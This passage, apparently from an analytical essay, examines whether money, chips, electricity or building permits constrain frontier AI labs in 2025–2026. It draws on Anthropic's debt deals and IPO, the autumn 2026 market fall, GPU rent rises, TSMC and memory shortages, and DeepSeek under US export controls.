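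The industry as a whole spends even more. Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft came to 2.3% of US GDP over the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) describes this as much bigger than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Not all of the spending is for AI, and much of the computing goes to customers other than the frontier labs.

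These comparisons overstate what a donor-funded lab would need, because customers can pay for their own inference. A lab that only did research would need about $12 billion a year, before paying any researchers, to match the compute that Anthropic put into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. An endowment that paid out 5% a year would have to hold $240 billion to cover this, about three times what the Gates Foundation held at the end of 2024. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so even that endowment would soon be too small to keep up.

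Donors collectively have that much money. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, according to the annual survey *Giving USA*, and $12 billion is 2% of that. But no research lab has ever attracted gifts close to this scale. The $3 billion that Stanford raised would cover three months of spending at $12 billion a year.

But the strongest argument for a donor-funded lab at the frontier is that a nonprofit can also sell things, so it would need gifts only to cover the gap between its costs and its sales. Anthropic has nearly closed that gap. Its spending on compute fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Over the first nine months of 2026 it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and a few very rich donors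 could cover a loss of that size.

Getting there was expensive. Anthropic's operating loss had been $5.2 billion over the same months of 2025, on revenue of only $2.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss for all of 2025 was $20.9 billion. A donor would have had to cover losses like these with no assurance that revenue would ever cover costs, and no share of the company if it did. A new lab trying to reach the frontier today on gifts alone would almost certainly fail, so the premise holds for such a lab. This doesn't rule out public funding, since a government that can pay for the National Institutes of Health could pay for a frontier lab.

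Donors could still fund a lab that was willing to follow the leading ones. The $137 million in cash that donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit would have paid for almost all of MiniMax's R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

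## Whether labs can raise what they need

Investors have so far paid for today's leading labs, which donors could not have done. Labs now order compute years before they have the sales to pay for it, so they depend on investors and lenders continuing to expect those sales. Anthropic's borrowing in 2026 is the best-documented case. In August, Epoch AI concluded from it that financing was unlikely to be the near-term limit on the growth of compute. That autumn tested the conclusion, as AI shares fell and lenders to data centres grew wary.

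### How Anthropic got nearly $50 billion of debt behind it

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was less than $9 billion at the time. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders later committed to the plan, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's sales rose sharply. About $34.5 billion of the debt was for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings to house them.

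Anthropic leases the chips for five years from a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one deal, rather than borrowing to buy them itself. The vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds that Apollo manages and buys more than a gigawatt of computing systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

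The debt has three tranches, or groups of lenders with different claims:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the vehicle loses money, the A1 and A2 lenders get repaid before the B lenders. The A1 and A2 lenders also have a guarantee from Broadcom, a chip company that earns more when labs install more TPUs. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It then has to cover whatever those lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

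Epoch AI treats the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to lenders, since the A2 lenders also have priority in repayment. At 8.5%, the A2 tranche would cost $660 million more a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore probably have afforded to borrow without the guarantee, but it is unclear whether anyone would have lent that much. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned down the unguaranteed notes because they hadn't seen the company's finances in detail.

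The buildings are financed in a similar way. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build a data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that Anthropic pays for the capacity. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. In return for this backing, it received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Google's promise takes effect only once a lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of delays.

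Epoch AI's conclusion follows in Anthropic's case. Lenders accepted the young company's promise of future payments, provided that a richer company backed most of it. But Anthropic had suppliers with a strong interest in helping it and annualised revenue that rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and few borrowers have either.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite share index closed at a record high on October 6. By the end of the month the Nasdaq 100, which tracks its largest companies, was about 10% below its peak, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Investors doubted that the heavy spending on chips and data centres would earn a return soon, and interest rates were rising. The data-centre companies Switch and Nscale and the energy developer SB Energy postponed their stock market listings. By late October, Anthropic's was the only big technology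 listing still scheduled, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026).

Anthropic then published figures that might have scared buyers off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It also disclosed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on November 5, they were discussing valuations of $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

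Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on November 18 despite the sell-off, selling shares for $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion of planned private sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own shares (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic stood to receive about $105 billion before fees. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, so it could probably have charged more.

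Money was not scarce at Anthropic even before the listing. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from the prospectus that thezvi quotes. In the following quarter it paid well above its usual rates for compute at short notice. A lab that has cash to spare and pays a premium for compute is short of compute. (The cash does have a purpose, since large bills are coming.)

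Money is tighter at OpenAI. In October it cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. In December it was still struggling to close the round, Landymore reported. But $20 billion is less than 2% of that valuation, and OpenAI could presumably raise more by accepting a lower share price. Its trouble so far looks more like a disagreement over price than a lack of investors.

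### Where lenders have pulled back

The companies that build and run data centres have had a much harder time raising money. In October, Bloomberg reporters spoke to more than 30 people involved in data-centre financing for *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, and all of them said raising cash had become significantly harder than a few months before. Yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%, and at least 18 riskier financings had yields of 10% or more. Volta, one of the smaller AI cloud companies, had to offer more than 11% on a $5 billion loan.

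Higher interest rates are a fairly small obstacle. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre borrowed the full $38 billion up-front cost, two extra percentage points of interest would add $760 million a year, raising the total annual cost by about 9%. Labs whose spending on compute multiplies every year can afford that increase.

A refusal to lend at any reasonable rate is more serious. Many banks limit how much they will lend to projects that depend on a single company, and Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI under a $300 billion deal, has run into those limits. According to Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, lenders balked at financing the expansion of a site in Abilene, Texas, if Oracle were the tenant, so the developer leased it instead to Microsoft, which has better credit. A shortage of finance for one lab's supplier can therefore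 shift capacity to another company without reducing the field's total compute.

Other deals shrank or stalled for various reasons. QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, tried to borrow $800 million in October and raised about $300 million. Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that some investors disliked the price and others already held as much QTS debt as they could. Blackstone could have offered more interest but didn't want to set an expensive precedent for its other borrowing.

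A physical shortage can lead to a shortage of financing. Oracle gave notice that events beyond its control might delay a New Mexico site meant for OpenAI. The cause was trouble securing electricity, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. The project's developer said that nobody's financial commitment had changed, but the notice frightened lenders to other projects, who began asking who pays when a site opens a year late.

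Anthropic can have trouble raising money too. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend $14 billion, plus a credit line, for a campus in Hubbard, Texas, that will house Anthropic's chips. The banks planned to sell the debt as bonds. *Bankernas AI-larm*, a Realtid article in Swedish relaying Financial Times reporting, reports that the bonds were likely to get a junk rating (below investment grade) because Google's guarantee takes effect only when the site is complete. But private lenders put up another $1.3 billion for the same project in August, according to *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026).

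### What the guarantees do

A guarantee persuades lenders to provide money by passing some of the risk of default to Broadcom or Google. This loosens the constraint on a single lab, but the field as a whole is then constrained by the few companies rich enough to give guarantees. Bloomberg reported that Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, had told clients it might soon be difficult to find buyers willing to take on more risk from the same few guarantors. The price of insurance against a default by Broadcom, Oracle or SpaceX had already risen to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers.

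The guarantors also have their own data centres to pay for. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to keep building. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect big technology companies to generate about half of the $3 trillion they are likely to spend on AI through 2028.

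Lenders would call on the guarantees if demand for AI fell, but that is also when second-hand AI chips would be worth least and Google's and Broadcom's own AI businesses would be suffering. Anthropic's loans therefore have fewer independent sources of repayment than the number of companies involved suggests.

This does not show that the guarantors have reached their limit. Technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in a single week that October, amid the worry. AI Central reports that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley have organised a second vehicle to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. At $63 billion, it is nearly twice the size of the first. Epoch AI's near-term conclusion has held for Anthropic but was too optimistic about borrowers in general.

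Those other borrowers matter to Anthropic because many of them are its suppliers, and a lab with plenty of money can still lose compute if its suppliers can't raise theirs. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments come with termination rights or conditions, such as a partner securing financing. Anthropic warned investors that if credit tightened, some of this capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more.

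### The case that capital is the bottleneck

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* states the opposite view most bluntly. The article appeared on the news site The Information as paid partner content and features executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing capacity, so they would gain if lenders saw their business as safer.

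If a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion and the world needs 156 gigawatts by 2030, the total could approach $7 trillion. Lenders hesitate because they expect chips to lose their value within about six years and think demand comes from only a few large customers. The executives reply that older chips still earn good returns and that they have many loyal customers.

Their later remarks support the headline less well. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that capital markets "will always have money" for projects with contracts from creditworthy customers. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, said that the difficulty could be less about capital than about coordination, because customers want capacity sooner than anyone can build it. By their account, how easily a cloud company can raise money depends on whether it has signed a strong customer such as Meta.

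Some lenders are also doubtful. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, the managing partners of Diameter Capital Partners, a credit investor, wondered whether the industry was too complacent in assuming it could borrow without limit for a $5.5 trillion build-out. Lenders have an interest here too, since borrowers who fear a shortage of credit will accept higher rates. But the lenders and Epoch AI could both be right, because Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the next year or so and the lenders' warning is about the rest of the decade.

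### The loop from revenue to compute

Anthropic and OpenAI can raise so much because their sales have grown so fast. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two labs' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the AI better.

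Revenue pays for compute directly and gives lenders confidence that a lab can keep up the payments on a long lease. The lab uses compute to run the experiments and training that improve the next model. More compute also lets it serve more customers, which matters when demand exceeds capacity, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter. A better model can then open up new uses. You and Bye suggest that the jump in 2026 may have come from coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

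A loop like this can stop on its own. Suppose that a lab always spends the same share of its revenue on compute, and that 1% more compute brings in 0.5% more revenue. If a new algorithm doubles the lab's revenue, the lab doubles its compute. That raises revenue by a further 41%, which pays for more compute and raises revenue by another 19%, and so on in shrinking steps, until revenue levels off at four times its original level. The loop would sustain itself only if 1% more compute brought in at least 1% more revenue. The real figure is hard to measure because algorithms have improved at the same time as compute and public awareness of the products have grown.

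Slower adoption could weaken the loop. You and Bye point out that a new technology spreads more slowly once most of its likely customers have it, so growth would then depend on models continuing to improve. Cheaper rivals could also weaken the loop. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that further cuts would leave the company with less revenue for every dollar it spends on computing.

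Anthropic's contracts make a fall in revenue especially dangerous. It must pay for much of its cloud computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract.

A rough calculation shows how much growth Anthropic needs. About $447.5 billion of its commitments fall between October 2026 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, it would take in $289 billion over that period. It also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and the listing should add about $105 billion. Meeting the commitments would leave about $79 billion for other costs, which would total roughly $95 billion at the third quarter's rate, excluding a one-off charge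 for donations. Some of those costs are pay in shares, which takes no cash.

If Anthropic stopped growing, it would use up nearly all its money by 2030, with about $448 billion of commitments still due after that. A sharp fall in sales would exhaust its money much sooner. Anthropic could get out of some of the conditional commitments, but giving up compute would weaken its next models.

### Labs outside the loop

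The loop does little for a lab that has not yet started selling. Anthropic spent 251% of its sales on compute in early 2025, which it could do only because investors covered the difference. An analysis by You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing AI models had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. That group included France's Mistral, the Chinese labs and Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. Google and Meta also build models, but they can use money from their other businesses to pay for them.

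Several start-ups dropped out of the race in 2024. Adept, which was building software agents, announced that its founders and part of its team were joining Amazon. It said that continuing to develop its own general models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, whose interim chief executive later told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become extremely hard to finance, even on a very large start-up budget. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 but did not find a way to earn much from its chatbot, and Microsoft hired most of its staff nine months after the funding round. By their own account, money was a binding constraint on the first two companies. Inflection's trouble was at least partly a lack of revenue, and a bigger funding round would only have postponed that trouble.

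Universities have even less. The Washington Post reported that Stanford University's language-processing group had fewer than 70 GPUs for all its work in 2024. OpenAI had 600 in 2017, though they were of an older and much weaker kind. A few million dollars would have greatly expanded what the Stanford group could do, so its shadow price of money was high, but no plausible gift would have taken it to the frontier.

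Nonprofit labs are in a similar position. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models for scientists. The award was one of the largest of its kind, and it would have paid for about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. The institute could not borrow the rest as Anthropic did, because it gives its models away and has no sales revenue to pay a lease.

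## Chips, electricity and permission to build

In late March 2026, Anthropic had cash to spare but couldn't get computers fast enough. Some of the heaviest users of its Claude model were using up an allowance meant to last five hours in 20 minutes. Anthropic had made the allowance run down faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI was closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

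### Outbidding everyone else

The shortage pushed up rents for chips. By May 2026 hourly GPU rents had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. By October rents were up 35% for Nvidia's H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally lose value as they age.

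Some buyers couldn't find any computing capacity at all. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report that they asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster in March and found everything taken.

Anthropic got round the shortage by renting from a rival, Elon Musk's xAI. That spring it rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 nearby. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its entire compute bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium. High prices and expensive workarounds are two of MCC's four signs of a binding constraint.

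The deal also supports the usual reply to concerns about shortages, that a lab with enough money can outbid others. Anthropic gained a very large data centre without waiting for anyone to build it. But the deal added no chips to the world's supply, and it left xAI with fewer for its own models.

The leading labs still have many other users to outbid for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs probably had less than half. The rest served smaller labs, cloud customers and recommendation systems such as Instagram's.

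This supply of other people's compute would not last long. Suppose two labs hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, most of their growth has to come from new production. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and high prices would probably stop the two labs sooner, because the last users to give up their chips would be those who valued them most. To keep quadrupling after that point, the labs would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

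Some of the shortage came from caution. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that labs want to build exactly as much capacity as they need, because unused capacity is ruinously expensive, but can't forecast their needs. Anthropic might have had more compute in March 2026 if it had risked more money on orders a year or two earlier.

By late November the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its rents for Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips by as much as 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in Waters's *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026)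 reports that Anthropic handed some chips back.

If SpaceX's rents had risen as much as market rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, a 35% cut would still leave them about 40% above January's level. The drop is also hard to interpret. Some smaller AI companies may have given up servers because they had enough, and others because financing became harder that autumn and they could no longer pay.

### Chip factories and memory

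Making an AI chip takes three main steps. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits for calculation. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to those circuits. TSMC then joins the two through advanced packaging.

The main bottleneck in this supply chain keeps moving. Packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). After TSMC enlarged its packaging plants, memory became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. The four biggest American designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

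Wafers were also running short by 2026. All the main AI chips were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which had mostly served phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also write that the big cloud companies would have spent more in 2026 if they could have got more chips. If that is right, some of the richest buyers in the world had more money for chips than they could spend.

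TSMC can't expand quickly because it has to build dust-free halls before it can install machines. It has nearly 20 plants under way and expects to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). But two new factories in Taiwan are due to start in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, and one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

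TSMC was also late to expand. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years into the AI boom. Heim explained that a chipmaker may go bankrupt if it builds a factory and can't keep it busy, so it distrusts a customer who suddenly wants a hundred times as many chips. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that by June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was calling the year's growth in demand "insane" and saying that the company was trying not to become the bottleneck.

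In the meantime, AI companies can outbid other industries for wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would still need packaging and memory. In October Wei said that packaging capacity still fell short of demand even though TSMC expands it every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and ordinary memory has become so profitable that manufacturers have little reason to switch to high-bandwidth memory unless AI companies pay more for it.

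So extra money can raise the field's supply of compute a little at once, leaving fewer chips for phones, and much more after a delay. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the costly machines that print the circuits. Such an offer addresses the obstacle Heim described, because it shifts the risk of overbuilding from the chipmaker to the customer.

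### Electricity

American data centres also have to wait for power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers now take three to four years to deliver gas turbines and large transformers, up from about 18 months. A new gas power station therefore takes at least four years. The paper projects that the US grid as a whole will have no spare capacity for large new customers by 2027. In Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data-centre market, new sites can wait up to seven years for electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that the big cloud companies can't power all the chips they have.

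A power station costs much less than the chips it powers. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that an H100 with its supporting equipment draws 1.7 kilowatts and costs about $30,000, while building enough gas power to run it costs between $1,500 and $4,000. Paying twice the normal price for electricity would add little to a lab's total costs.

Labs and cloud companies have therefore begun to build their own power plants on site, known as behind-the-meter power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for such plants, about 20 of them ordered in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of computing on more than five hundred gas engines. Turbines were hard to get, so buyers turned to engines and fuel cells. The number of manufacturers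 with large orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

A power plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues say that a lab could earn this back in 20 days, because a gigawatt used to serve customers can bring in $100 billion a year. Labs earn far less on average. Forecasters expected Anthropic to have at least five gigawatts by the end of 2026, and its annualised third-quarter revenue, spread over five gigawatts, is less than $14 billion per gigawatt. Even at that rate, the plant costs less than five months' revenue, far less than a lab would lose by waiting several years for a grid connection.

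Ordering a generator is easier than getting it to run. Only about three gigawatts of American computing will run on such generators by the end of 2026. Gas pipelines run late, as one did at Oracle's New Mexico site, and skilled workers are scarce. Financing is also difficult because lenders want a customer with a long contract, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer needs money for deposits before it can offer that schedule.

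### Permits and votes

Developers also need permission. An air permit for on-site generators can take a year or more even in the fastest states, so companies choose states partly for their rules. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and xAI put its power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were temporary, then approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines in March 2026. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

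Permits also matter for the grid. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of power projects after signing agreements to connect them to the grid run by PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this largely to refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permitting accounted for 29% of changes to project schedules there and supply-chain delays for 23%.

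Local voters have begun to object to data centres. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 measures that would restrict data-centre construction. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire relayed in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use, and air pollution.

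A developer that loses one of these votes can usually go to another county, so the measures probably slow the industry more than they shrink it. State or national bans would be more serious, because money can't get a developer past a ban that applies everywhere. Limits could also apply to the models themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, and OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability.

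### Two forecasts, checked against 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Epoch AI found that electricity would probably be the first limit on this growth, followed by chip manufacturing.

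In its central estimates, power was the tightest constraint. North America had about three gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2023, and utilities' plans left room for about 30 in the United States by 2030. If the largest company held a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about eight gigawatts and need six. Chips looked less limiting, since chipmakers' plans allowed for a run more than four times as big as the trend required. But the estimates were very uncertain, and the range for power alone was two to 45 gigawatts.

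Data-centre power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It predicted that American data centres of all kinds would add about 50 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. Epoch AI also predicted campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030. The biggest site in November 2026, run by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had just over one gigawatt for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

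The 2024 forecast deliberately excluded any growth in power supply beyond what utilities and analysts had projected, though it noted that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more. Many companies have since paid for them. Epoch AI itself argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. In 2026, at least, chips ran short before power did. Epoch AI had expected memory and packaging to be in short supply, but not wafers. Power could still become scarcer than chips before 2030 if the grid runs out of spare capacity and on-site plants are delayed.

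A later forecast by Epoch AI concerns delay. The more compute a lab wants, the further up the supply chain it has to go, and the longer it waits:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
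| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI assumed that investors would pay for one increase in scale, wait to see what it earned, and only then pay for the next. Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to that wait, which would slow growth. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

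So far the slowdown has not happened. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Companies take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The main reason is probably that investors didn't wait between steps. Anthropic's long-term commitments, for example, cover several steps at once.

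Those commitments don't eliminate the delays. A lab that wants chips from a new factory in 2030 has to persuade someone to fund the factory in 2026, so money and physical limits are harder to separate over a decade than over a year.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab that can't simply buy the chips it needs. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because they were half as efficient in model design and training and half as efficient in their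 use of data. By that estimate, the controls restricted chip sales to labs that already needed more chips than their foreign competitors.

Two years later, minutes leaked from a meeting between Liang and DeepSeek's investors. Zhang reported on them in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, when neither Liang nor the company had confirmed them. According to the minutes, Liang doubted that DeepSeek could spend even 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on chips. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. OpenAI had more than 80 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Much earlier, an outside analyst had guessed in ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had 50,000 such GPUs, so either that guess was too high or the count in the minutes is incomplete.

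DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round from outside investors. (The English version of the minutes on the Chinese news site 36Kr overstates the fundraising figures by a factor of ten.) If Liang could not spend 20 billion yuan on chips, most of the new money could not relieve his main shortage, and DeepSeek's budget was not limiting how much compute it could get.

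But according to the minutes, Liang also said that China invests far less capital in AI than the United States, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as today's largest even if it spent the whole round on computing. His remarks are consistent if export controls are what limits DeepSeek now and money would limit it without them. While the controls last, another billion dollars would do little for DeepSeek. If the United States lifted them, DeepSeek could spend its $7.4 billion within months and would then be short of money, since OpenAI expected to spend nearly seven times as much on compute in 2026 alone. Liang may also have overstated the effect of the controls, because a founder whose models trail the leaders' has an interest in telling investors that foreign export rules are to blame.

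Chinese labs can buy chips from Huawei instead, but not enough of them. According to the minutes, Huawei's newest system is comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and the main constraint is production capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured China's AI centres in 2025, found that people there treated the supply of energy "as a given", according to Fortune (2025). China is therefore short of chips rather than electricity, and a new power station would help DeepSeek much less than it would help a data centre in Virginia.

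The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of it to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new rules closed that market. Epoch AI reports that American chip designers were soon using nearly all of the world's supply. The rules affected who got the memory more than the total supply, which made compute scarcer for DeepSeek and somewhat easier to find for its American rivals.

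Liang's explanation of China's lag has changed. In 2024 he said that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and didn't know how to organise talented people. According to the minutes, he now attributes even the gap in talent to computing power.

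## Whether people and ideas are scarcer than money

Several well-known AI researchers disagree with Liang that compute is what AI lacks most. They think the leading labs have plenty of compute but too few good ideas about how to use it. If they are right, building AGI depends on new insights, which labs can't buy directly as they can data centres.

### The case for ideas

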